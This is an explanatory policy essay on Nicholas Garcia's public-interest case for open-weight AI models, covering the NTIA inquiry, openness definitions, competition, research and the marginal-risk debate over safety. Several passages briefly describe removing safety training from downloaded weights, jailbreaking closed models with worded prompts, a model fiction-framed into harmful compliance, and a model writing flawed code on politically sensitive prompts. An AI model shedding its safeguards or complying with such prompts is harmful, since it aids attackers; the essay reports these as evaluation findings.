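# Nicholas Garcia's public-interest case for open-weight AI models

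## Who Garcia is, and what Public Knowledge means by an open model

Nicholas P. Garcia is an American lawyer at Public Knowledge, a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that promotes free expression, an open internet and public access to creative works and tools. Since 2024 he has argued that the public gains when AI developers let anyone download their models, because smaller companies can compete, researchers can work without asking permission, and outsiders can scrutinize the technology. He also argues that the evidence of danger so far does not justify restricting such releases. These models are called "open-weight" because developers release their weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds.

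Public Knowledge's *Our Team* page gives his title in 2026 as Senior Policy Counsel. He has held it since the summer of 2024, when Public Knowledge promoted him and gave him the lead on its AI work. Before joining the group he prosecuted cybercrime, fraud and organized crime in the Bronx, and he has a master's degree in ethics as well as a law degree, according to Library Futures' *Nicholas P. Garcia*. Tech Policy Press, in *Nick Garcia*, also names him as a founding organizer of the Public AI Network. (Public AI means publicly funded and publicly accountable computing power, data and models.)

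Garcia's employer, Public Knowledge, also works on broadband, net neutrality, copyright and the regulation of internet platforms. Much of that work reflects a worry about monopoly, that a few companies may end up controlling a technology everyone else needs. The group has much the same worry about AI.

### What someone with the weights can do

A language model is a very large file of numbers plus a much smaller program that runs them. To train it, the developer feeds it text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. The developer repeats this an enormous number of times, and once training stops, anyone with a copy of the file has the trained model.

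With a closed model, only the developer (or a licensed partner) has the file. The user sends a request to a server and gets an answer back. The developer can log the request, filter it, change the model overnight or retire it. Someone who has downloaded the weights is in a different position:

- They can run the model privately, on their own machine or with a host they choose, so that their data need never reach the developer. AI World's *The new engines of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an idea of the hardware: a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory runs a coding model of 30 billion weights at usable speed.
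- They can inspect it, recording what happens inside the model as it works on a prompt, and they can test it as often as they like.
- They can fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on their own examples until the behavior changes. AI World counted more than 1,700 public fine-tunes of one small model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.
- They can keep it. The copy goes on working if the developer raises prices, changes its mind or goes bankrupt.

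Permanence also makes people nervous. A developer can fix a dangerous flaw in a closed model on the server, but nobody can recall an open model's weights from thousands of hard drives.

### The executive order and the request for comment

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Section 4.6 required the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights and then report to the president. The job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy.

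The order covered "dual-use foundation models". A foundation model is a large general model that people can adapt to many tasks. To count as dual-use, it had to have at least tens of billions of weights, broad training data and a wide range of uses. It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so.

NTIA dated its request for comment February 20, 2024, and gave the public thirty days from publication. NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* contains nine questions, most of them in several parts. Among other things, the agency wanted to know:

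- what "open" or "widely available" should mean, and whether a number of recipients (10,000? a million?) should settle it;
- how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones;
- how their risks compare with those of closed models and of ordinary software;
- what they do for competition, research, safety and equity;
- whether publishing the training data and code as well would change the risks or the benefits;
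- whether anyone can regain control of weights that are already out;
- what governments, and hosting sites such as Hugging Face, should do about any of this.

NTIA received 332 comments and published its report in July 2024. President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025.

Public Knowledge's comment is dated March 27, 2024, and carries the names of Garcia, then a Policy Counsel; John Bergmayer, the group's Legal Director; and their colleague Elise Phillips. Shortly before, the group had also signed a joint letter to NTIA with other civil society organizations and academics. Garcia extended the argument in statements and filings during 2024 and 2025, but the comment remains the fullest version.

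In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips (2024) begin by objecting to the order's vocabulary. They doubt that "foundation model" will last as a regulatory category. Regulators like it because there are few such models, they cost a great deal and they perform best. But small models were improving quickly, and demand was growing for models that run on consumer hardware. Their prediction has proved about half true. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows capable models at every level of hardware, but the best one that fits on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below the leader on a widely used index, and the best that fits on one server scores ten below.

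They also object to the term "dual-use." In a truly dual-purpose tool, they write, the useful function brings the dangerous one with it. A system that patches software vulnerabilities needs nearly the same skills as one that exploits them, and its developer knows this from the start. A language model, they argue, is general-purpose, so any danger comes from its overall ability to handle language and code rather than from a particular design choice. This description seems right, but it doesn't make the danger smaller, and a regulator could accept it and still worry about the same models.

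### Weights alone are freeware

The 2024 documents use "open foundation model" for what is now usually called an open-weight model. Garcia and colleagues think "open" should mean much more than releasing the weights. They compare releasing weights alone to freeware.

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, and then compile it into a form that only a machine can use. Freeware is the compiled program, given away without the source. Anyone can run it, but they cannot easily find out how it works or build a different version. Open-source software comes with the source code and with permission to change it. In the same way, Garcia and colleagues argue, a developer who posts only the weights has handed over a finished product. They list what else an outsider needs:

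- documentation of the architecture, so that others can understand and replicate the design;
- a model card, which is a short summary of how the developer trained the model, with how much computing power, and what its limits are;
- the code for preparing the data and for training, validating and testing the model, ideally under a license that lets others reuse it;
- the inference code, which turns a prompt into an answer;
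- the training, testing and evaluation data, or at least detailed information about them, which the authors call "perhaps most importantly" needed.

The comparison is accurate for studying a model but less so for modifying one. Changing a compiled program without its source is laborious, whereas thousands of people fine-tune downloaded weights, some of them on ordinary hardware. Weights are therefore more useful than freeware to a tinkerer, but about as opaque to someone who wants to know why the model behaves as it does. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades releases by degree of openness, calls the weights "the most inscrutable component".

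Since openness comes in degrees, Garcia and colleagues want policy to reward every step toward it, within limits set by privacy, security and ethics. They want additional duties and oversight for developers who stay fully or mostly closed, because such developers escape public scrutiny and keep useful technology from others. Much of the debate around the executive order treated open release as needing justification, whereas Garcia and colleagues expect closed developers to justify their choice.

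The spectrum has two problems. The authors don't say how to weigh one component against another, such as how much credit a developer should get for publishing the training code while keeping the data secret. Also, the order's category depended on the weights alone, which is understandable because someone who wants to misuse a model needs little else. It treated a bare set of weights the same as a release with all its training data. The spectrum is a good measure of how accountable a release makes its developer but a poor measure of how dangerous the release is, and much of NTIA's inquiry was about danger.

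### Two releases compared

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out in July 2026. AI World placed it behind only two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) lists the Kimi family under open weights, meaning anyone can download and run the trained model. He lists Olmo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), under open source, which for him also requires the training data and code.

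Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement of November 2025 describes models of 7 and 32 billion weights, released with their data, their code and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intermediate stages of training. The difference for an outsider looks like this:

| What an outsider wants to know | Kimi K3 (weights) | Olmo 3 (weights, data, code, checkpoints) |
|---|---|---|
| How does it do on my own tests? | Run them | Run them |
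| What happens inside it as it answers? | Record it | Record it, and compare stages of training |
| Had it already seen the test questions? | Guess from its answers | Search the training data |
| Did it learn from another model's output? | Guess from its answers | Look in the training data |
| Which examples taught it this behavior? | No direct way | Trace them, change them and retrain |

The fourth row was at issue in July, when American commentators wondered whether Moonshot had got its results by distillation, or training on the output of someone else's model. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) reported that Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, tried K3 and wrote that he did not think distillation could explain its performance. His view is some evidence, since he works for a competitor, but it is an impression from using the model, and access to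 the weights does not make a much better test possible.

The last row has a worked example. Late in training, developers often show a model pairs of answers, one marked as preferred and one as rejected, and train it toward the preferred kind. This made Olmo 3 more capable, but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as a request for dangerous instructions presented as fiction. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, looked for the cause.

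Because Ai2 had published every pair, the researchers could trace part of the problem to pairs in which the preferred answer went along with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. They then altered the data and measured whether this reduced the problem while preserving the gains in ability. Their method also showed that Olmo had become more likely to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change few people would think to test for.

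This account comes from Ai2, which has an interest in promoting its own openness, and the researchers explained only part of the regression. But the method depends on the published pairs and checkpoints, so nobody outside Moonshot could repeat it on Kimi K3.

The more open model is also much weaker. Ai2 claimed only to have narrowed the gap with the best open-weight models of Olmo's size. Its newest fully open release, which *Introducing Olmicro* presented on November 30, 2026, consists of five models with at most 2.7 billion weights. The models that outsiders can study most thoroughly matter least commercially, and it is uncertain how far lessons from them apply to a model like K3.

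### What most "open" releases disclose

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. The definition requires the weights, the training code, and either the training data or a detailed account of how the developer assembled it. Public Knowledge had asked for nearly the same things seven months earlier, including the option to describe the training data instead of releasing it.

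Hardly any prominent release meets it. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data recipe the Open Source Initiative (OSI) requires. The sixteen were probably the big names, because fully open models do exist. Mozilla praises a Swiss one that a public consortium released with weights, data and training code, and Olmo would presumably pass as well. Nvidia publishes a good part of the data for its Nemotron models, though not all of it, and Lambert uses them as his example of the middle of the spectrum. OSI's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) therefore goes too far when it states that open-weight models share no component except the weights.

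Licensing is a separate matter from disclosure. Gabriel Toscano of Duke University, working with OSI, collected about 20,000 models on Hugging Face with the word "open" in their name or description. *Open Source AI Discovery*, which he presented in October 2025, reports that 58% of them had an unknown license. Many of these are small adaptations of other people's models, and their uploaders may simply not have bothered to specify a license.

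The large companies' deliberate choices are more revealing. They tended to put standard open-source licenses on smaller or older models and custom, restrictive ones on their flagships. Alibaba required a separate license for products with more than 100 million monthly users. Meta withheld the rights to its Llama 4 multimodal models from people and companies based in the European Union.

Developers of open models seem to grant permission to use them more often than they share information about them. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data carry a license OSI approves. Such a license lets people do nearly anything with the weights, but it contains no information about how the developer made them. By OSI's figures, about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads on Hugging Face, so the undisclosed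 choices of a few developers end up in many products whose makers cannot examine those choices.

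## How open weights are meant to serve competition, research and public scrutiny

In the NTIA comment, Garcia and colleagues claim that open models benefit competition, research and public scrutiny in ways that closed models cannot match. Of the three arguments, the one about competition relies most on history and faces the most serious objection.

### What a new company saves

Pre-training, the first stage of training, takes so much computing power that only a few companies can do it for the best models. Anyone else needs a deal with a cloud provider, and the largest providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) sell AI models too.

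A company that downloads a trained model skips the initial training. It can spend its money on fine-tuning and building a product, and it needs no special relationship with a cloud provider to get started. It also benefits from training data it could not have collected itself.

This lets the company compete in products such as legal research or customer service, but not in developing leading models. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) argue that an outsider could fine-tune Meta's Llama 2 but could not have turned it into the much better Llama 3. That required the training data, which Meta kept, so Meta alone decided what the next Llama would be.

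### The Bell decree of 1956

Garcia and colleagues' main precedent is the antitrust suit the US government brought in 1949 against the Bell System, the dominant telephone company, for shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. Under the 1956 settlement, Bell had to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every industry except telecommunications. This let anyone use 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents.

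Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation*, tried to measure what happened next by counting how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's, since inventors cite the earlier work they build on. Citations might have risen anyway, so the economists matched Bell's patents with similar patents that Bell did not own and the decree did not cover (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*).

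Over the first five years, citations to Bell's patents rose by 17%, or about 1,000 citations. Watzinger and colleagues put the value of the resulting patents at up to $5.7 billion, though they call this a back-of-the-envelope figure. Young companies, small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase. The result does not depend on the transistor, Bell's most famous invention.

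This gain supports Garcia and colleagues' argument, but almost all of it came in other industries, where 58% of Bell's patents had their main use. The decree did very little within telecommunications. Bell's local telephone companies refused to connect any telephone that Bell's own manufacturing arm had not made, so a rival that used Bell's patents to design a better telephone would have had almost nobody to sell it to.

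Garcia and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that compulsory licensing is ineffective where a dominant firm has other ways of shutting rivals out. The finding deserves more than a footnote, because they use the decree to predict that open weights will lower barriers in the AI market itself, where today's large AI companies operate, as Bell did in telecommunications. The study better supports the prediction that open weights will help companies in industries the AI developers don't control.

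Even that prediction needs a caveat, because the decree kept Bell out of other industries. A small semiconductor company therefore had no reason to fear Bell as a competitor, but no similar decree keeps OpenAI or Google out of legal research.

The decree was also compulsory and covered all of Bell's patents, whereas a developer of open-weight models decides what to release and when to stop. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, points out that Bell's parent company, AT&T, had held back inventions such as the answering machine and the speakerphone because they might hurt its existing business. On the other hand, a patent only describes an invention, while model weights are a working product, even if they explain little about how the model was made, as the freeware comparison implies.

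### Can today's incumbents shut rivals out?

In *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue that releasing weights does not spread power if the same few companies keep control of computing power, access to customers, training data and skilled people. For example, a biomedical start-up that fine-tunes an open model has to rent cloud computing to serve it to customers at scale, often from a company that develops competing models. The start-up may also depend on that company's tools to build its product, which would make it subject to the company's prices and terms of use.

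An incumbent can even gain from openness. Nobel and colleagues' earlier article gives the example of Chromium, the open-source code behind Google's Chrome browser. Microsoft's Edge and the independent browser Brave are now repackaged versions of Chromium, which gives Google a great deal of control over how the web develops.

A 2026 survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData supports part of this. The most common obstacle to using open models was the cost of infrastructure or computing, which 27% of developers named. Only 17% said the models were not good enough. Open models also reached production (use in a live product) 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, a gap Mozilla blames on poor tooling.

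Even with high costs, control of computing power looks like a weaker barrier than Bell's refusal to connect a telephone, at least while cloud hosts compete with one another. Bell's rivals had no other network to turn to, but a start-up that dislikes Amazon's terms can try Microsoft, a smaller host or its own machines.

Distribution looks more like Bell, because a company that owns the assistant or office software through which people use AI can make its own model the default, and a cheaper open model may never reach those users. It is hard to tell how much this matters, because newcomers can reach businesses that buy AI directly more easily than they can reach consumers who use whatever comes with their phone.

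Garcia's earlier work contains most of a reply to Nobel and colleagues' 2026 article. The 2024 comment listed public computing power and commercially available data alongside open weights as things new developers would need. In a filing on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, Garcia (2025) warned that a few corporations would otherwise keep monopolistic control of computing power, data and expertise, which are three of the four items on Nobel and colleagues' list. He can agree with their diagnosis and answer that open weights are one of several things developers need, and that public investment would supply others.

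This is a good answer to the charge that Garcia overlooked the problem, but it makes the competitive benefit of open weights depend partly on public investment that may never come. It also leaves out distribution. In his filing, Garcia proposes investment in computing, data and publicly developed models, none of which would get an open model onto a phone whose maker prefers its own.

### The market in 2026

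Open models also have to be good enough to compete. Sebastian Raschka, who writes books and a newsletter about language models, measured how far they lag behind closed models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each major open-weight release, he counted the days since the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as well on the same index.

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out.

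Other methods give larger gaps. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so private tests may better predict how it will do on a customer's own work. All of these figures leave out models that closed developers have built but not released.

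Still, the gap between open and closed models used to be much wider. SemiAnalysis compared models on four tests, setting the best result of each period at 100 on each test. Meta's Llama 2 averaged 39.9, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 averaged 94.1, against 95.5 for GPT-4o. Since then closed models have kept improving and open ones have stayed a few months behind, which is probably close enough for most commercial uses.

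The companies keeping up are mostly Chinese. Mozilla looked at traffic in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Eight of the ten most heavily used models had open weights, and seven of those eight came from China. DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on August 3, after Google had led for 51 weeks. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so these figures are weak evidence of how readily everyone else would switch.

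Garcia and colleagues hoped that open weights would help small companies compete with Big Tech. The strongest open-weight competitors, however, did their own expensive training. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, far more than the other open models Artificial Analysis (2026) compared it with, so Moonshot can't have simply fine-tuned one of those. The leading American open-weight model comes from Amazon, itself a Big Tech company. DeepSeek is closer to what Garcia and colleagues hoped for because, as Nobel and colleagues note, a hedge fund built it rather than one of China's technology giants.

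Open models put pressure on the established American companies, but there is less evidence that they have produced new American developers to challenge those companies. New companies that build products on downloaded models would not appear in these rankings.

Prices give a mixed picture as well. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis compared what it cost to complete a task with several models:

| Model | Weights | Cost per task |
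|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $1.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $0.94 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | $0.04 |

An open model near the top of the market costs about as much as a closed one. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one) for K3, up from $4 for K2.6. DeepSeek also raised its output prices in August, to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their earlier level, according to Mozilla.

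Open weights put some limit on such price increases. Where the license allows it, another company can host the same model and charge less than the developer, which nobody can do with a closed model. But serving a model with 2.8 trillion weights takes a lot of hardware, so for the largest models this limit holds only if several companies can afford to host them.

### Research, and uses that large companies neglect

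Open weights matter to researchers partly because of cost and partly because of control. A downloaded copy stays the same, so other researchers can repeat an experiment on it years later. They can also alter the model and see what changes.

Nobel and colleagues cite experiments on mathematical reasoning by Niklas Muennighoff and others that depended on the open weights of Alibaba's Qwen. The experiments also used reasoning traces from Google's closed Gemini, so the researchers still relied partly on a closed model. Another study found that Llama 3.1 did about as well as leading closed models at suggesting diagnoses for complex cases from a Boston teaching hospital. A hospital can run an open-weight model like Llama without sending patient records to an outside company.

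Garcia and colleagues also expect open models to serve people whom large companies ignore, even where serving them would be profitable. As examples, Mozilla cites a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs offline on their phones.

Both cases show the value of a model that its users control. But the Māori case is an awkward example of openness, because its license is meant to keep the recordings with the communities that gave them. Garcia and colleagues would presumably accept that, since they want openness within limits of privacy and ethics. The case also shows that the people an AI system serves sometimes have good reasons not to share everything.

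The comment suggests how much sharing can be worth by citing an estimate that values open-source software at more than $8 trillion. The figure comes from *The Value of Open Source Software*, a 2024 Harvard Business School paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. The paper estimates that companies would have to spend $8.8 trillion if this software did not exist and each company that uses it had to write a replacement. Writing all of it once would cost about $4 billion, so nearly the whole sum comes from counting the same code again for each company that uses it.

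The software company Synopsys examined 1,067 commercial codebases and found some open-source code in 96% of them. Garcia and colleagues explain this in a footnote, but in the main text they mistakenly write that open source "constitutes 96% of commercial software".

The $8.8 trillion estimate for open-source software doesn't carry over to AI models. Without open models, most companies would rent a closed model rather than pre-train their own. An open model is therefore worth the difference in cost to them, plus the value they place on privacy and control. Running a model also takes expensive hardware for every answer, whereas most software costs very little to run once written.

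Open-source software also improves because its users send their changes back. Intel and AMD, for instance, regularly contribute code to Linux so that it works well on their chips, and other Linux users benefit. Nobel and colleagues argue that this cannot happen with weights alone, because contributors can't predict how a change will affect the rest of the model without understanding and experimenting with the training data. Their claim may be too strong, but there is no routine way to combine the 1,700 public fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B into a better Qwen3-8B. The comment's claim that shared models will "improve for all" is therefore much more plausible for a release like Olmo 3, which includes its data and code, than for weights alone.

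### What outsiders can check

Open weights are meant to aid public scrutiny by letting academics, journalists and civil society groups download a model and test it without asking the developer. They can look for bias and security flaws, and regulators can check whether it complies with civil rights, privacy, consumer and labor law. Garcia and colleagues thought this especially important in 2024 because no binding testing standards applied to closed models.

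Auditors can do some of this testing without the weights. For example, they can send a closed model thousands of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the answers. But they then depend on the developer not to block the requests or change the model during the test.

Nobel and colleagues use an imaginary accident to separate the kinds of access an investigator might need. A self-driving car hits a Black woman in a wheelchair who is crossing a street at night. An open-weight release supplies only the model's weights, which would let experts examine whether the model gives less priority to some pedestrians, or to people in poor light. They would also need the training data to find out whether the model had seen enough night scenes and wheelchairs, and the car's logs, which belong to whoever operates it, to find out what the car detected that night.

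In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, wrote code with severe security flaws when prompts contained politically sensitive terms such as "Tibet" or "Falun Gong". Nobel and colleagues write that the bias appears to be in the weights themselves.

Someone using DeepSeek's own online service might have noticed the same pattern, but they could not have ruled out a filter or a hidden instruction on the company's servers as the cause. To rule those out, a tester needs the weights so they can run the model somewhere else. But they can't tell from the weights whether DeepSeek trained the model to behave this way or whether the behavior was a side effect of something else, though the training data might show which.

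Open data allows different discoveries. Researchers found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used dataset for training image models, which they could do only because the dataset was open. Nobel and colleagues mention that some language models often use the word "delve", possibly because their training text includes formal Nigerian English, but outsiders can't confirm this without the data.

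Flaws in open-weight models are also easier to find than to remove. A programmer who discovers a bug in open-source software can often see the cause and propose a fix. Someone who finds a bias in a model can fine-tune their own copy, but a deeper repair may have to come from the developer, and even then copies of the old weights remain in use.

This kind of outside testing also covers only models whose developers choose to release the weights. Researchers learn little about Claude or GPT from examining DeepSeek's weights, however thoroughly they do it. Public scrutiny of those closed models would depend on the additional duties Garcia and colleagues want for closed developers, especially what the law required them to disclose and who it required them to give access to.

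## The answer to safety arguments for restricting release

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that campaigned for AI safety legislation, recommended that the government keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. It did so in *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), dated two days after Public Knowledge's own comment to NTIA. Garcia and colleagues need an answer to this recommendation, because cheaper products and better research would matter little if the same models helped someone start an epidemic.

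### What a developer gives up

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, summarized the worry in the company's July 2026 statement on open weights. He wrote that open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones because it is very hard to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and because nobody can withdraw the weights after release.

Guardrails are hard to maintain because much of a model's caution comes from extra training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a think tank on defense policy, told NTIA that this training has largely failed to remove the underlying abilities, and that users who have the weights can reverse it fairly easily and cheaply. People also get around the safeguards on closed models, usually with cleverly worded prompts, but the developer of a closed model can see the requests, block the account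 and fix the weakness.

Developers cannot withdraw open model weights once copies have spread. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that came out of the inquiry, gives the example of the French company Mistral, which released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, also concluded that a model can look harmless on release and become too dangerous later. People keep finding better ways to prompt a model, fine-tune it and connect it to other software, and these can bring out abilities that nobody saw when it came out. If MIRI is right, even an honest and thorough test before release can't show that a model will stay safe.

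The size of the best models somewhat weakens the point about monitoring. NTIA noted that people are more likely to run large models in commercial data centers, where legal demands have more effect. Few people can run a model like Kimi K3 at home, and a company that rents out the hardware could refuse a customer. This doesn't help with smaller models or with a government that has its own data center.

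### Marginal risk

Garcia and colleagues want regulators to assess an open model's marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what closed models and other technologies already make possible. They took this test from *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), a joint letter that Public Knowledge had signed two days earlier with 22 other organizations and a group of academics. The letter credits *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a paper that Sayash Kapoor and colleagues had published that February. Kapoor also signed the letter.

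The signers were more cautious than Garcia and colleagues. They wrote that they did not claim openness was always beneficial, and that it might make AI's risks worse in some situations. Garcia and colleagues wrote in their comment that open models "generally present only marginal risks". They were using "marginal" in its everyday sense of "small", although a marginal risk in the technical sense can be any size.

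The arithmetic is simple enough to do with invented numbers. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of carrying out some crime with existing tools, a 5% chance with a closed model whose safeguards sometimes fail, and a 6% chance with an open model of the same ability. Without the open model, the attacker would use the closed one, so the open model adds one percentage point. Now suppose the closed model's developer improves its safeguards and nothing else changes:

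| Closed model's safeguards | Attacker's best chance without the open model | Chance with the open model | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% (closed model) | 6% | 1 point |
| Better | 3% (closed model) | 6% | 3 points |
| Perfect | 2% (existing tools) | 6% | 4 points |

The marginal risk of the open model quadruples although the model is the same. An open release therefore looks safest when closed developers are careless. NTIA saw this danger and warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one.

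The difference in safeguards can be large. The nonprofit SaferAI gave offensive cyber tasks and potentially dangerous biology tasks to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of them and was only a few months behind leading closed models in its ability on such tasks. Each such task that a closed model refuses and can't be tricked into doing adds to GLM-5.2's marginal risk.

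The choice of baseline matters too. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it went beyond the risk from closed models, other technology, and open models already released. Suppose ten more open models follow the one in the table, and each raises the attacker's chance by one percentage point. A regulator who blocks only releases that add more than two points will allow all ten. The attacker will then have a 16% chance, compared with 2% using the tools that existed before.

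NTIA had a good reason to compare new releases with old ones, since blocking a new model doesn't affect those already released. The comparison therefore suits decisions about a single release, but a regulator who wants to know whether the whole policy is working also needs a fixed baseline. Garcia and colleagues compare open models with closed models and "other technologies", but they don't say whether those technologies include earlier open models.

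Percentages also leave out how bad the crime is. If attackers make 1,000 attempts, raising their success rate by one percentage point means ten more successes, which is tolerable for phishing emails but not for pandemics.

### An example that suits the argument

The comment applies the test to only one danger, disinformation. Someone could modify an open model to produce fake images or text, but Photoshop and closed models can produce them too, so the open model may add little to the danger. The joint letter gives another reason in a footnote quoting an article by Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, which says that disinformation campaigns are not limited by the cost of making the material. If that is right, open models would make little difference by making the material cheaper to produce.

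This is a reasonable argument about disinformation, but the safety case was mainly about biological weapons, cyberattacks and the fact that nobody can recall released weights. The comment mentions cyberattacks only in passing and doesn't discuss the other two.

A similar argument applies to biology. NTIA pointed out that making a pathogen takes laboratory equipment and expertise, so information may not be the highest barrier. It also found that no model available in 2024, open or closed, helped more with biological weapons than sources on the internet did. But NTIA expected that models with better multi-step reasoning might, and models have become much better at reasoning since then.

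Amodei worries that a capable enough model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defense would take years. He says testing should settle whether this worry is justified. If he is right, a regulator cannot wait for clear evidence of harm the way it could with fake images.

Cyberattacks are a harder case for Garcia and colleagues than disinformation because carrying them out largely involves reading and writing code, which is what language models do best. Attackers already had plenty of free tools in 2024, and NTIA thought AI might merely continue a long trend toward cheaper attacks. Much better evidence was available by 2026.

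### The other replies

Garcia and colleagues' objection to the term "dual-use" supports a broader argument about general-purpose tools. They quote the writer Cory Doctorow, who argued that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the ones we dislike, and that the closest anyone can get is a computer with spyware that enforces outsiders' rules against the owner's wishes. Garcia and colleagues expect strict requirements on AI to have the same result, harming privacy and free speech. Where neither developers nor deployers can realistically prevent a misuse, they would punish the people who commit it.

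Much of this answer matches the safety case. Doctorow's argument implies that a model someone fully controls can't be made to refuse only the bad requests, and CNAS told NTIA the same thing. The two sides disagree about how to respond. Garcia and colleagues accept some misuse in exchange for tools that people control, as with email, while CAIP would keep the most dangerous tools out of general circulation. Punishing misuse works tolerably well for fraud, where there is usually time to investigate and most of the harm is limited, but it does little to help after a pandemic.

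Their doubts about "foundation model" as a category have held up better. NTIA found that people were using open models far below the executive order's size threshold to make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent. A rule for very large models would not have covered these. But this is an objection to defining dangerous models by size, and a regulator could instead define them by what they can do in tests. The finding may even strengthen the case for concern, since smaller models are easier to run unobserved.

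Garcia and colleagues also argue that outside scrutiny makes open models safer, as it does open-source software. Scrutiny works less well against deliberate misuse than against accidental flaws. A company that runs open-source software wants the security update, but someone who has removed a model's safeguards will prefer to keep using that version after a safer one is released.

The joint letter also argues that restricting the publication of weights might violate the First Amendment. It cites two rulings from around 2000 in which federal appeals courts treated encryption source code as protected speech, although one court later withdrew its opinion. In the other case, the judges reasoned that source code lets programmers exchange ideas. That reasoning is harder to apply to bare weights, which Public Knowledge itself compares to freeware, because people can read source code but not weights.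 A release like Olmo 3, which includes code and data, would have a stronger claim to protection.

### NTIA's conclusion and Garcia's response

In July 2024, NTIA recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future. It said the government should collect evidence on the risks, evaluate it against thresholds set in advance, and be ready to act, possibly by restricting access.

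Public Knowledge published Garcia's response the same day. He called the recommendation to preserve openness "an important policy landmark" and said NTIA had correctly concluded that many of the supposed reasons for restrictions lacked concrete evidence. He also welcomed NTIA's monitoring plans, since his group had asked for flexible regulation.

Garcia's account of the report is accurate but somewhat one-sided. NTIA thought the evidence was too weak to tell whether the marginal risks of open models outweighed their benefits. Garcia emphasized the weak evidence for the risks and said restrictions would sacrifice "significant" benefits, but NTIA was also unsure how large those benefits were.

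NTIA also identified a problem with waiting for evidence. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, so proof that a kind of model is too dangerous to release might arrive only after someone has released one. The developer could then shut down a closed model but couldn't recall copies of an open one, so the policy of waiting would already have failed.

To get around this, NTIA suggested using closed models as an early warning. Open models usually reach the same abilities months or years later, so officials could test the best closed models to see what open models would later be able to do, and prepare. The plan works only if the delay is long enough and someone uses the time to prepare.

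### Cyberattack and defense in 2026

Open-weight models are now about half a year behind closed models in cyber abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the gap at six to seven months on October 16, 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got a similar result. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

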